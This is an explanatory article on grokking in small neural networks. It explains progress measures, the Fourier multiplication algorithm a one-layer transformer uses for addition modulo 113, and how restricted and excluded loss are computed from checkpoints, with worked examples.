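# Tracking Circuit Formation During Grokking with Mechanistic Progress Measures

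## What is grokking, and what is a progress measure?

Grokking is when a neural network starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. A neural network is a function with thousands or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time so that the network gives the right answers on a set of examples. Researchers evaluate the network on a test set, which contains examples not used in training. A network that gets only the training examples right has memorized them, while one that also gets the test examples right has generalized. Usually the two scores improve more or less together, or the test score stalls and people stop the run. In a grokking run, the test score stays near chance for thousands of steps after the training score becomes perfect, then rises to perfect in a comparatively short stretch.

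A progress measure is a number, computed from a network during training, that changes gradually before performance changes suddenly. For grokking, a good progress measure would show whether anything useful was happening inside the network while its test accuracy stayed flat.

Power, Burda and colleagues discovered the effect at OpenAI and described it in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to fill in tables of binary operations. Each entry has the form $a \circ b = c$, and every number is given to the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4 or that the symbols are numbers at all. In their best-known run, the operation was division modulo 97, which is arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours, and the network trained on half of the table. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under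 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. The loss on those unseen entries, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are, rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall for good.

The delay depends heavily on how much of the table the network sees. When the network learned to compose permutations of five objects from 25 to 30 percent of the table, removing one percentage point of training data increased the median time to generalization by 40 to 50 percent. With plenty of data, the training and test curves ran close together. On some operations, such as $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, the network memorized the training examples but never generalized, even with 95 percent of the table.

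Most work on progress measures uses a simpler operation, addition. The reference setup comes from *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 112, followed by an equals sign, and must output $a + b$ modulo 113. It trains on about 3,830 (30 percent) of the $113 \times 113 = 12{,}769$ possible pairs and is tested on the rest.

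The network is a one-layer transformer. It represents each input symbol as a list of 128 numbers and passes these through four attention heads (components that move information from one position in the input to another) and then 512 neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, with one update step per epoch using all the training pairs. Training accuracy reached 100 percent early. Test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100 percent. The same happened with all five random seeds (different random starting points).

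### Loss, logits and weight decay

For each input, the network produces 113 scores called logits, one per possible answer. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, giving answer $c$ the probability $e^{z_c} / \sum_{c'} e^{z_{c'}}$, where $z_c$ is the logit of $c$. The cross-entropy loss on that input is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the right answer, so it is close to zero when the network is confidently right and large when it is confidently wrong. Training loss is the average over the training pairs, and test loss is the average over the held-out pairs. At each step, the training procedure computes the gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights that raises the training loss fastest, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

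Accuracy is cruder than cross-entropy. It only counts how often the right answer has the highest logit, so it can reach 100 percent and stay there, while cross-entropy cannot reach zero. If the right answer's logit exceeds each of the other 112 by a margin $m$, accuracy is perfect for any positive $m$, but the loss is $\log(1 + 112e^{-m})$, which is 0.56 at a margin of 5, 0.005 at 10 and about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ at 20. Doubling all the logits doubles the margin, so a network that already answers everything correctly can always lower its loss by scaling its logits up, most easily with larger weights. Nanda and colleagues make this point against the common summary of grokking as learning that continues after the loss has hit zero. Their finished network has a test loss of $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$, about what a uniform margin of 20 would give.

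Weight decay pushes the other way by steadily shrinking the network's weights. In this setup, the AdamW optimizer applies it. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, it multiplies every weight by 0.999 at each step, in addition to the gradient update. A weight that gets no gradient updates loses about 63 percent of its size in a thousand steps. So the weights keep changing after the network has memorized its examples, because lowering the loss further requires bigger logits while decay keeps shrinking the weights that produce them.

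In their modular addition runs, Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without some form of regularization, the general name for training rules that discourage overfitting. Dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, could replace weight decay in some runs. Power and colleagues' division run, however, grokked without weight decay when trained for a million steps. Nanda and colleagues speculate that an instability of the optimizer acts as a hidden regularizer in such runs. Both groups agree that weight decay helps a great deal. On the permutation task, Power and colleagues found that it more than halved the data a network needed, compared with most other interventions they tried. In the modular addition runs, networks trained on 30 to 50 percent of the pairs grokked, those trained on 60 percent or more generalized at once, and those trained on 10 or 20 percent had not generalized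 after 40,000 epochs.

A circuit is a part of a network's computation that carries out an identifiable algorithm. In a grokking run there is a memorizing circuit, which works like a lookup table and gives right answers only on the training examples, and a generalizing circuit, which gives right answers on all inputs. Both can exist in the same weights at the same time and both add to the same logits, so training accuracy, which is 100 percent throughout, doesn't show how much of each the network contains.

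### Hidden progress on sparse parity

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) gave the clearest early demonstration that training can advance while its usual indicators are flat. It studied a different problem, sparse parity. The input is a string of $n$ random bits, each written as $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is the product of the bits at a secret set of $k$ positions. The network has to learn from labeled strings which positions matter. With 50 bits and a secret set of three, there are 19,600 candidate sets.

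The task is awkward because a learner gets no partial credit for finding some of the secret positions. If the secret positions are 1, 2 and 3 and a learner has settled on 1, 2 and 4, it answers $x_1x_2x_4$ when the truth is $x_1x_2x_3$. The answer is correct when the product of the two is $+1$. The shared bits cancel in that product, leaving $x_3x_4$, which is $+1$ exactly half of the time, so the learner does no better than chance with two of the three positions right. The same holds for every wrong set, however close.

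Networks learned the task anyway. Barak and colleagues tried fifteen main configurations, from ordinary two-layer networks to single neurons with unusual activation functions, with batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. In nearly all of them, error stayed at chance level for a long time and then fell rapidly.

Their explanation starts with the gradient at the first step. If a neuron's weights all start at 1, it is active whenever at least half of the bits are $+1$. The average push on weight $i$ is then the correlation between whether the neuron is active and the product of the label and bit $x_i$. If $i$ is one of the secret positions, multiplying by $x_i$ cancels that bit out of the label and leaves a parity of $k-1$ bits. If $i$ is irrelevant, multiplying by $x_i$ adds a bit, giving a parity of $k+1$ bits. The neuron's activity is a majority vote over the bits, which correlates more strongly with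 parities of fewer bits. The relevant weights therefore get a larger push than the irrelevant ones from the start, and Barak and colleagues call the difference a Fourier gap.

The gap is small, of order $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, and detecting it above sampling noise takes roughly $n^{k-1}$ examples. They used the gap to prove that a two-layer network with initial weights of $+1$ and $-1$, trained on large enough batches, learns sparse parity. The proof needs batches so large that a single step already reveals the secret positions, but in the experiments batches of one example were enough. They left this difference as an open problem.

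Why does the error stay flat and then drop? For this they analyzed an idealized network that splits the input into $k$ blocks of $n'$ bits, with one secret position in each, computes a weighted sum of every block and multiplies the sums together. Here each relevant weight grows at a speed equal to the product of the other $k-1$ relevant weights. If all of them start at 1 and have common value $v$, then

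$$\frac{dv}{dt} = v^{k-1}, \qquad v(t) = \bigl(1 - (k-2)t\bigr)^{-1/(k-2)}.$$

The larger $v$ is, the faster it grows, so it rises slowly for most of the run and then sharply as $t$ nears $1/(k-2)$. The error stays near 50 percent until $v$ is comparable to the combined noise of the irrelevant weights in its block, which is about $\sqrt{n'}$. With four secret positions and blocks of 100 bits, $v$ has to reach about 10, which takes 99 percent of the total time. By the general theorem, for $k$ of at least 3, the share of the run with an error of 49 percent or more approaches 100 percent as the blocks get longer. The calculation has no randomness after the starting point, so the sudden drop in error comes from smooth growth in $v$.

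In real networks, they tracked $\lVert w_t - w_0 \rVert_\infty$, the largest distance that any single weight has moved from its starting value. Sampling noise makes each weight do a random walk, which after $t$ steps has typically strayed by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{t}$. A weight that also gets a steady push moves in proportion to $t$ and eventually moves farther than the rest. When they plotted this number next to the loss, its growth was clearly distinguishable from pure noise while the loss was still flat.

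Two limits on this result matter for grokking. First, most of the parity experiments gave the network fresh examples at every step, so there was nothing to memorize and the training curve plateaued too. Grokking appeared only in a side experiment, where a network with a small fixed training set and suitable weight decay first overfitted and later generalized. Second, the definition of a progress measure is broad. Barak and colleagues include any function of the training state that helps predict the time left until convergence, and they acknowledge that this is a weak requirement. For a program that tries every candidate set in a fixed order, the number of candidates tried so far would qualify.

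### The random-walk alternative

In a rival account, nothing builds up during the plateau. Millidge (2022) presents it in *Grokking Grokking*, a blog post labeled as mostly speculative intuition. A large network can fit its training data with many different weight settings, and with enough weights, those settings form a connected surface. In this account, training first brings the network to a more or less arbitrary point on the surface, most likely one that overfits. The random choice of examples in each batch then moves the weights along the surface until, perhaps much later, they reach a region that generalizes. If this walk has no memory, no progress measure can exist even in the weak sense of Barak and colleagues, because the current weights would give no information about how much longer generalization will take.

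Barak and colleagues reported several observations that count against random search as an explanation of how networks learn parity. None of a million trials finished early by luck, although a blind search is more likely to succeed on its first try than on any later one. Runs that shared their initial weights but drew different batches finished at similar times. Making the network extremely wide, which should give a random search more chances to succeed, brought no proportional speedup. These results are good evidence against blind search but only indirect evidence against Millidge's version, because a network that gets fresh parity examples at every step has no memorized solutions to wander among.

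The modular addition runs provide more direct evidence about the random-walk explanation. Nanda and colleagues used every training pair in every update, which removes the batch noise that is supposed to drive the walk, and their networks still grokked. The gradient was also nonzero after memorization because, as explained above, cross-entropy loss can always be reduced further. Nanda and colleagues agree with Barak and colleagues that progress toward the generalizing algorithm is continuous, but they allow in an appendix that chance may help form the first rough pieces of a circuit.

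In *Addendum to Grokking Grokking*, Millidge (2023) concedes that the argument doesn't explain why a random walk should end up in generalizing regions and stay there, as networks that have grokked rarely seem to stop generalizing. Millidge proposes that batch noise pushes weights, on average, toward flatter parts of the loss surface, which gives the walk a direction. These flat regions also take up far more volume, and solutions in them tend to generalize.

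More recent theory keeps the surface and mostly drops the randomness. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) shows that with very small weight decay, training splits into a fast phase that fits the data and a slow drift that begins at a time of order $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the decay strength. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) proves a similar result in the limit of tiny learning rates and tiny weight decay: once the network has memorized the training data, gradient descent in effect minimizes the size of the weights while still fitting the data. Some researchers still defend the random account. *How to explain grokking* (Kozyrev, 2024), for example, models training as Brownian motion and applies ideas from thermodynamics. In *A Survey on Grokking*, Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026) classify the random account as "stumbling in the dark" and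 judge that it explains the delay intuitively but is inconsistent with what Barak and colleagues found.

### Two requirements

If progress is continuous, the next step is to find a metric that tracks it and to define the criteria that metric must meet. Nanda and colleagues set stricter criteria than Barak and colleagues did. They want metrics that "precede and are causally linked to the phase transition" (the sudden change in performance) and that vary more smoothly than performance does. Smooth metrics are easy to find, but smoothness alone is not enough. As language models grow, their scores on many benchmarks jump while their cross-entropy loss falls smoothly, and the loss curve does not explain why the jumps happen.

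To find their metric, Barak and colleagues started from a theorem about the gradient. Nanda and colleagues instead analyzed the trained network to identify the algorithm it uses to add, then looked for traces of that algorithm earlier in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a progress measure as a number computed from a model's internals that varies continuously as a mechanism forms. It notes that researchers typically derive the measure from the completed mechanism, then apply it to checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training. For modular addition, the two main measures are restricted loss, which is computed from only the algorithm's part of the logits, and excluded loss, which is computed with that part removed.

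The requirement that a measure change before the jump in test accuracy is easy to check after training, by plotting both over the checkpoints. The causal requirement is harder to check. The training step count also rises before every jump without causing it, and the same could be true of a number computed from the network's internals. Showing a causal link requires changing the quantity, or the process that drives it, during training and seeing whether the jump happens at a different time.

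## What algorithm does the finished network use, and how is that known?

The network that Nanda and colleagues trained adds by moving around a circle. If the numbers 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around the circle, adding $b$ to $a$ means starting at $a$ and moving forward $b$ places. Sums past 112 wrap around to the start, so 100 + 50 lands on 37, the answer modulo 113. The network does this with sines and cosines, the two coordinates of a point on a circle. Nanda and colleagues call this the Fourier multiplication algorithm.

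### From two numbers to 113 logits

The algorithm represents each number as a point on several circles. Each circle has a frequency $w_k = 2\pi k/P$, where $P$ is the modulus (here 113) and $k$ is a whole number. On circle $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, so adding 113 to a number moves it $k$ full turns around the circle, back to the same position.

First, the network turns $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$ for a few values of $k$, and does the same for $b$. It doesn't need to calculate these values, because training can store them in the embedding, a table with 128 numbers for each symbol.

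Next, the network works out where $a+b$ sits on each circle. Write $x$ for the angle $w_k a$ and $y$ for the angle $w_k b$, so that $a+b$ sits at the angle $x+y$. Its coordinates follow from the identities

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y,$$
$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y.$$

This is the hard step because it multiplies a value that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$, and a neural network mostly does weighted addition. The attention heads and the neurons do the multiplying.

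Finally, the network compares the sum with every candidate answer $c$:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c).$$

Here $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are fixed numbers for each answer, stored in the output weights, so this step is a weighted sum again. Adding up the circles gives the logit of $c$,

$$z_c \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the strength of wave $k$. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so every wave peaks at the right answer.

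### Why one wave is not enough

Call $a+b-c$ the error of answer $c$. In principle one wave would be enough, since only an error of zero gives a cosine of exactly 1, but some wrong answers come very close. With $k = 14$, an error of 8 moves $14 \times 8 = 112$ steps around a circle of 113, one step short of a full turn, and the cosine is still 0.998. Because 113 is prime, every wave has a wrong answer that falls one step from a whole number of turns. The right answer would then lead by only 0.0015 times the strength of the wave. A margin of 10 between logits would need a strength of about 6,500, which is hard to maintain under weight decay.

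A second wave removes that rival. With $k = 35$, an error of 8 moves 280 steps, which is two full turns and nearly half of another, so the wave is at −0.990. The two waves add up to 0.008 for this wrong answer and to 2 for the right one. They fail at an error of 16, where both are high, and a third wave with $k = 52$ helps there. The five waves in the network, at equal strength, give these values:

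| Frequency $k$ | Right answer | Error of 8 | Error of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Sum | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

The worst case for this set is an error of 16 in either direction. The right answer now leads by 2.41, so a strength of about 4 per wave is enough for a margin of 10.

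The number of frequencies a network needs grows slowly with the modulus $P$. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a number of frequencies proportional to $\log P$ is enough for a margin that also grows like $\log P$, though networks can learn solutions with a single frequency. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 512 neurons to add modulo 23, and it used all 11 available frequencies.

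### Frequencies in the weights

Nanda and colleagues applied the discrete Fourier transform to the network's weights to find out which waves it uses. Any list of 113 numbers is exactly equal to a constant plus 56 cosine waves and 56 sine waves of various sizes, and the transform computes those sizes. There are only 56 frequencies because, at whole numbers, waves $k$ and $113-k$ are the same except for the sign of the sine. A list with a regular rhythm contains a lot of a few waves and almost none of the others, while a list of random numbers contains every wave in similar amounts.

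The embedding had only six non-negligible frequencies across the 113 input symbols, and the later layers made significant use of five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. These five are the network's key frequencies.

The same five key frequencies appear in the neuron-to-logit map, a table with 113 rows and 512 columns that records how much each neuron raises or lowers the logit of each answer. A cosine and a sine for each frequency give ten directions, each a weighted combination of neurons. When Nanda and colleagues rebuilt the map from these ten directions alone, the difference from the original was under 0.55 percent of the original's size.

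Those ten combinations carry $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$, as they should if the network uses this algorithm. For example, over all input pairs, the combination for the cosine at $k = 14$ consists mostly of the two products in the first identity above. The product of cosines has a coefficient of 44.6 and the product of sines has one of −43.6, so the combination is close to 44 times the cosine of the summed angle. In each of the ten directions, one wave in $a+b$ accounts for 93.2 to 98.2 percent of the variance, which is how much the value varies from one input pair to another.

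For 433 of the 512 neurons, waves at a single key frequency and products of two such waves explain over 85 percent of the variance in each neuron's activation. These neurons fall into groups by frequency, and each group affects the logits only through cosine and sine waves at its own frequency. The group for $k = 14$ has 44 neurons.

The evidence is weakest on how the network multiplies. Two of the four attention heads compute some of the products. A head multiplies the information it carries by its attention weights, and in these two heads both are waves of the same frequency. The neurons compute the rest. Each neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, and Nanda and colleagues did not explain how this produces clean waves in $a+b$. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains it for a related network whose attention is fixed.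 There, each neuron works like one thin rectangle under a curve, and the sum over neurons approximates the area, which is proportional to $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. He and colleagues found that summing over neurons has a similar effect in their two-layer network. Each neuron's output contains unwanted waves as well as the useful one, but the unwanted waves are shifted by different amounts in different neurons and mostly cancel in the sum. The sum still has false peaks at $2a$ and $2b$, each half as high as the peak at the right answer. Restricted and excluded loss depend only on the logits, so none of this affects them.

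### The logits as a grid

The same transform works on logits. For a fixed answer $c$, the logits for all input pairs form a grid, with $a$ down the side and $b$ along the top. The two-dimensional transform writes this grid as a sum of patterns, each the product of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$. There are $113 \times 113 = 12{,}769$ such patterns, as many as there are cells.

If the network adds, the logit should depend only on $a+b$, so all cells in the grid with the same sum should have the same value, forming diagonal stripes. By the identities, a striped pattern $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ combines just two of the 12,769 patterns, cosine times cosine and sine times sine, both at frequency $k$. The matching sine stripe combines two more, so five key frequencies require 20 patterns. Nanda and colleagues measured the size of every pattern across all the answers and found exactly 20 of significant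 size.

They also fitted the formula for $z_c$ directly to the logits. With only five adjustable strengths $\alpha_k$, the formula explains 95 percent of the variance in about 1.44 million logits, one for each combination of input pair and answer.

### Removing parts of the network's computation

A good fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because two different algorithms can produce similar logits. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), the plain sum of cosines explained 81 percent of the variance in artificial logits built from another published method for modular addition. Nanda and colleagues' fit also leaves 5 percent of the variance unexplained, and the network could depend on that part.

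An ablation settles that by deleting part of a network's computation and measuring what happens to its performance. Nanda and colleagues transformed the logit grids, set some of the patterns to zero, turned the result back into logits and calculated the loss again. Deleting any one key frequency raised the loss significantly. Deleting any other frequency did no harm. They then deleted everything except 40 patterns belonging to the key frequencies, and the loss fell by 70 percent. Similar tests on the neurons gave the same picture:

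| What is left | Loss |
|---|---|
| The whole network | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Logits: only the 40 patterns at key frequencies | $7.2 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Logits: only the five fitted cosines | $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Neurons: only the ten key directions | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Neurons: everything except the ten key directions | 5.27 |

A network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of $\log 113 = 4.73$, so without the ten directions this one does worse than guessing. The improvement in the other rows is tiny in absolute terms because the loss was already close to zero. It is still informative, because deleting nearly all the patterns would have raised the loss if any of the deleted ones had mattered. The loss probably fell because the deleted patterns had acted as noise, narrowing the margin on some pairs.

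Deleting a few large components might hurt any network, whatever algorithm it uses. *Grokking Can Be Steered* controls for this in smaller networks that add modulo 31, where there are 15 frequencies. In the five networks trained in the ordinary way, keeping only the six strongest input frequencies preserved 86 percent test accuracy on average, compared with 40 percent for six random frequencies. Removing the six strongest left 19 percent, while removing six random ones left 62 percent. So it matters which frequencies are removed, though these networks needed about seven frequencies to get close to full accuracy and were less sparse than the modulo 113 network.

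The result also held in the four other networks that Nanda and colleagues trained from different random seeds. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing all the others cut it to about a quarter of its original value. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) also found sparse frequencies, using modulus 97. Based on one run of each network, five frequencies accounted for 98.5 percent of the embedding's energy (the sum of its squared wave sizes) in a transformer and about 75 percent in two networks without attention.

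The choice of frequencies does change between runs. The networks trained from the four other seeds each ended with three or four key frequencies, and not the same ones. Even runs with the same seed can end with different frequencies. In 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a rerun of the modulo 113 setup ended with 21, 26, 34 and 44, while an earlier run with the same settings, seed and training pairs had ended with those four and 6. 575-lab attributes the difference to tiny variations in how the graphics processor rounds its sums, which grow over 40,000 steps.

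The ablations matter most of all this evidence for tracking grokking, because they give a loss that can be plotted next to the training and test loss, and because they also work on a network that is far from finished. The progress measures are the same ablations applied to earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss keeps only the constant and the waves in $a+b$ at the key frequencies, and excluded loss deletes the key frequencies. The key frequencies have to come from the end of the same run, since another run may have settled on different ones.

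## How are restricted and excluded loss calculated?

Both measures split the logits of a saved checkpoint into the waves in $a+b$ at the key frequencies, which the Fourier multiplication algorithm produces, and everything else. Restricted loss is the loss computed from the waves alone, and excluded loss is the loss computed from the rest. Neither calculation changes the network's weights.

A checkpoint with no generalizing circuit should have a restricted loss near 4.73, the loss from guessing uniformly among 113 answers, and an excluded loss close to its ordinary training loss. A checkpoint that relies entirely on that circuit should have a restricted loss near zero and an excluded loss of 4.73 or higher.

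### The procedure

As before, $P = 113$ and $w_k = 2\pi k/P$. $K$ is the set of key frequencies, and $L_c(a,b)$ is the logit that a checkpoint gives to answer $c$ on the pair $(a,b)$.

1. Train the network and save a copy of its weights at regular intervals. Balcells (2024), in *Grokking Modular Addition*, reproduces the analysis of the modulo 113 run with code from a training course, and has a copy for every 100 epochs.

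2. Find the key frequencies in the last copy. Take the neuron-to-logit map $W_L$, whose entry $W_L(c,n)$ is the effect of neuron $n$ on answer $c$. For each $k$ from 1 to 56, compute
$$u_k(n) = \frac{2}{P}\sum_c W_L(c,n)\cos(w_k c), \qquad v_k(n) = \frac{2}{P}\sum_c W_L(c,n)\sin(w_k c),$$
and then the size $\sqrt{\sum_n u_k(n)^2 + v_k(n)^2}$. The frequencies whose size is clearly above zero make up $K$.

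3. Load one checkpoint, run it on all 12,769 pairs and record every $L_c(a,b)$. This gives 113 grids, one per answer, with about 1.44 million numbers in total.

4. For each answer $c$, compute the average logit and the strength of each key wave:
$$M(c) = \frac{1}{P^2}\sum_{a,b} L_c(a,b),$$
$$A_k(c) = \frac{2}{P^2}\sum_{a,b} L_c(a,b)\cos(w_k(a+b)), \qquad B_k(c) = \frac{2}{P^2}\sum_{a,b} L_c(a,b)\sin(w_k(a+b)).$$

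5. Add the key waves back together to get the algorithm's part of the logits:
$$G_c(a,b) = \sum_{k\in K}\bigl[A_k(c)\cos(w_k(a+b)) + B_k(c)\sin(w_k(a+b))\bigr].$$

6. Form the two sets of altered logits. The restricted logits are $M(c) + G_c(a,b)$, and the excluded logits are $L_c(a,b) - G_c(a,b)$.

7. Put each set through the softmax and take the average cross-entropy loss, over all pairs for restricted loss and over the training pairs for excluded loss.

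8. Repeat steps 3 to 7 for every checkpoint, with the same $K$ throughout.

Step 2 involves some judgment because Nanda and colleagues take the frequencies with "nontrivial coefficients" and give no numerical cutoff. This works because used frequencies have much larger coefficients than unused ones in a fully trained network. Balcells's code finds the same five frequencies by taking the Fourier transform of each neuron's activations over all input pairs and picking the frequency with the most energy for each neuron. Its loop stops at frequency 55, so it would miss a key frequency of 56.

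Steps 4 to 6 are a shortcut for a longer calculation, which computes all 12,769 Fourier coefficients of each grid, sets the unwanted ones to zero and transforms the result back. Both methods give the same answer because the wave patterns are orthogonal on the full grid, meaning that if two different patterns are multiplied cell by cell, the products add up to zero. The strength of one pattern therefore doesn't depend on which others are in the calculation. According to *Neel’s Modular Arithmetic Model*, a set of reading notes on the original analysis, Nanda and colleagues also write out the wave patterns in their notebook and project onto them instead of calling a library's two-dimensional transform.

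Step 7 requires 64-bit arithmetic. The finished network's loss is about $2 \times 10^{-7}$, and 32-bit numbers just above 1 are spaced $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ apart, so many of the individual losses would round to exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

### Ten, 20 or 40 patterns

Descriptions of these ablations give different counts of what stays in. Nanda and colleagues define restricted loss as keeping the constant and 20 terms, while their ablation of the finished network keeps 40. The numbers fit three ways of counting:

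| Patterns left in at each key frequency | Per frequency | Five frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Waves in $a+b$ | 2 | 10 |
| Products of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$ | 4 | 20 |
| Those products, plus waves in $a$ alone and in $b$ alone | 8 | 40 |

Since $\cos x\cos y = \tfrac12\cos(x+y) + \tfrac12\cos(x-y)$, keeping each of the 20 products at its existing size also keeps waves in $a-b$, which the algorithm doesn't need. To keep only waves in $a+b$, the products must be combined in the fixed proportions given by the addition identities, which leaves 10 independent waves.

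Balcells uses code attributed mostly to Nanda. It builds the two fixed combinations for each key frequency, projects the logits onto them, and restores the constant in a separate correction. The procedure above follows that version. For excluded loss, the code subtracts the same two combinations for each frequency, so deleting all five key frequencies removes 10 of the 12,769 directions.

The choice of which patterns to keep affects the restricted loss. On the finished network, Balcells measured a loss of $2.0 \times 10^{-7}$ over all pairs before any ablation and $1.1 \times 10^{-9}$ with only the ten waves and the constant. With 40 patterns, Nanda and colleagues got $7.2 \times 10^{-8}$. If the right answer's logit exceeded every wrong answer's by the same margin, that margin would be about 20, 25 and 21 respectively. The patterns beyond the ten waves evidently add some noise even at the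 end of training. They could matter more at a half-trained checkpoint, so restricted losses from different implementations are not always comparable.

### Which pairs count

Nanda and colleagues specify that they compute excluded loss on the training pairs, but they don't say which pairs they use for restricted loss. Balcells computes restricted loss both on all 12,769 pairs and on the training pairs alone, and finds that the two curves are identical.

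The calculation nearly guarantees this agreement, which weakens it as evidence for Balcells's view that the key waves serve only the generalizing solution. The restricted logits depend only on $a+b$, so all 113 pairs with the same sum get the same logits and the same loss. Restricted loss is therefore an average of 113 numbers, one for each sum. The training set contains about 34 of the 113 pairs for each sum, so its restricted loss is an average of the same 113 numbers with almost the same weights. The two losses would agree for any network, including one that had only memorized.

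Unlike restricted loss, excluded loss is calculated only on the training pairs, because it measures how well the network does without the algorithm, and a memorizing circuit does well only on the pairs it has memorized. On test pairs, the loss would be high at the start of the run, when the network is confidently wrong, and still high at the end, when the ablation has removed everything useful. Balcells describes excluded loss as a loss over the whole dataset, but the code uses only the training pairs, as Nanda and colleagues do.

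Excluded loss is scored only on the training pairs, but the sums in step 4 run over the whole grid, so it also depends on the network's logits for pairs it was not trained on. The calculation needs the test inputs but not their correct answers.

### A worked example

Suppose two circuits produce all of a network's logits. The generalizing circuit raises the right answer by $g$ on every pair. The memorizing circuit raises the right answer by $m$ on training pairs, and on each test pair it raises one wrong answer by $m$. All other logits are zero. Suppose also that the ablation separates the two circuits perfectly. The four losses are then

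$$\text{training} = \log\bigl(1 + 112e^{-(g+m)}\bigr), \qquad \text{restricted} = \log\bigl(1 + 112e^{-g}\bigr),$$
$$\text{excluded} = \log\bigl(1 + 112e^{-m}\bigr), \qquad \text{test} = \log\bigl(1 + e^{m-g} + 111e^{-g}\bigr).$$

Now let the network shift from one circuit to the other while $g + m$ stays at 16:

| $g$ | $m$ | Training loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss | Test accuracy |
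|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 4.73 | $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 16 | 0% |
| 4 | 12 | $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1.12 | 0.0007 | 8.0 | 0% |
| 8 | 8 | $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.71 | tie |
| 12 | 4 | $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.0007 | 1.12 | 0.001 | 100% |
| 16 | 0 | $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 4.73 | $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 100% |

Training loss is the same in every row, so it doesn't show the change. Test accuracy jumps from 0 to 100 percent when $g$ overtakes $m$, even though both change steadily. Until then, the memorized wrong answer has the highest logit on every test pair. The restricted logits leave that answer out, so at $g = 7$ and $m = 9$, restricted loss is already 0.10 while test accuracy is still zero and test loss is 2.1.

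The plots need a logarithmic axis to show small changes in excluded loss. In the example, when $m$ falls from 16 to 15, excluded loss rises from $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ to $3.4 \times 10^{-5}$. This rise is invisible on an ordinary axis next to a test loss of 14 or more, but it is a clear step on a logarithmic axis, and each further drop of 1 in $m$ adds a step of about the same height. Restricted loss falls from 4.73 to 3.74 over the same change in $m$. It cannot get close to zero early on, because the right answer's logit must be $\log 112$, or 4.7, above those of the 112 other answers just to reach a probability of one half.

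In a real network, the sum of five cosines raises the logits for some wrong answers as well as for the right one, so $g$ corresponds to the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answers. The ablation also doesn't separate the circuits perfectly.

### How much of the memorized part gets through

Nanda and colleagues base excluded loss on the idea that a memorizing solution should be spread over the whole Fourier spectrum, so deleting a few waves should leave it almost intact. One can calculate how much of it remains by considering a simple lookup table.

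Suppose the table raises the correct answer's logit by $m$ on every training pair and does nothing elsewhere. For any answer $c$, the pairs that add up to $c$ modulo 113 form a diagonal stripe of 113 cells in the grid. A fraction $f = 0.3$ of them, about 34, are training pairs, so the table's grid for $c$ contains $m$ in those cells and zero everywhere else.

The next step is to put this grid into step 4. In all 34 cells $a+b$ equals $c$ (modulo 113), so $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ always has the same value, $\cos(w_k c)$. The sum is

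$$A_k(c) = \frac{2}{P^2}\cdot fP \cdot m\cos(w_k c) = \frac{2fm}{P}\cos(w_k c),$$

and $B_k(c)$ is the same with a sine. Step 5 then gives

$$G_c(a,b) = \frac{2fm}{P}\sum_{k\in K}\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

At the right answer, every cosine is 1, and the total is

$$\frac{2f|K|}{P}\,m = \frac{2\times 0.3\times 5}{113}\,m \approx 0.027\,m,$$

where $|K|$ is the number of key frequencies. So about 2.7 percent of the memorized logit ends up on the algorithm's side of the split, and 97.3 percent stays where it belongs.

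For a table with $m = 16$, the leak is 0.42. It raises the excluded loss from $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ to about $2.0 \times 10^{-5}$, a tiny increase compared with the rise to 4.73 once the network depends on the algorithm. It also lowers the restricted loss from 4.73 to about 4.3, so a restricted loss slightly below chance level doesn't prove that a generalizing circuit has begun to form.

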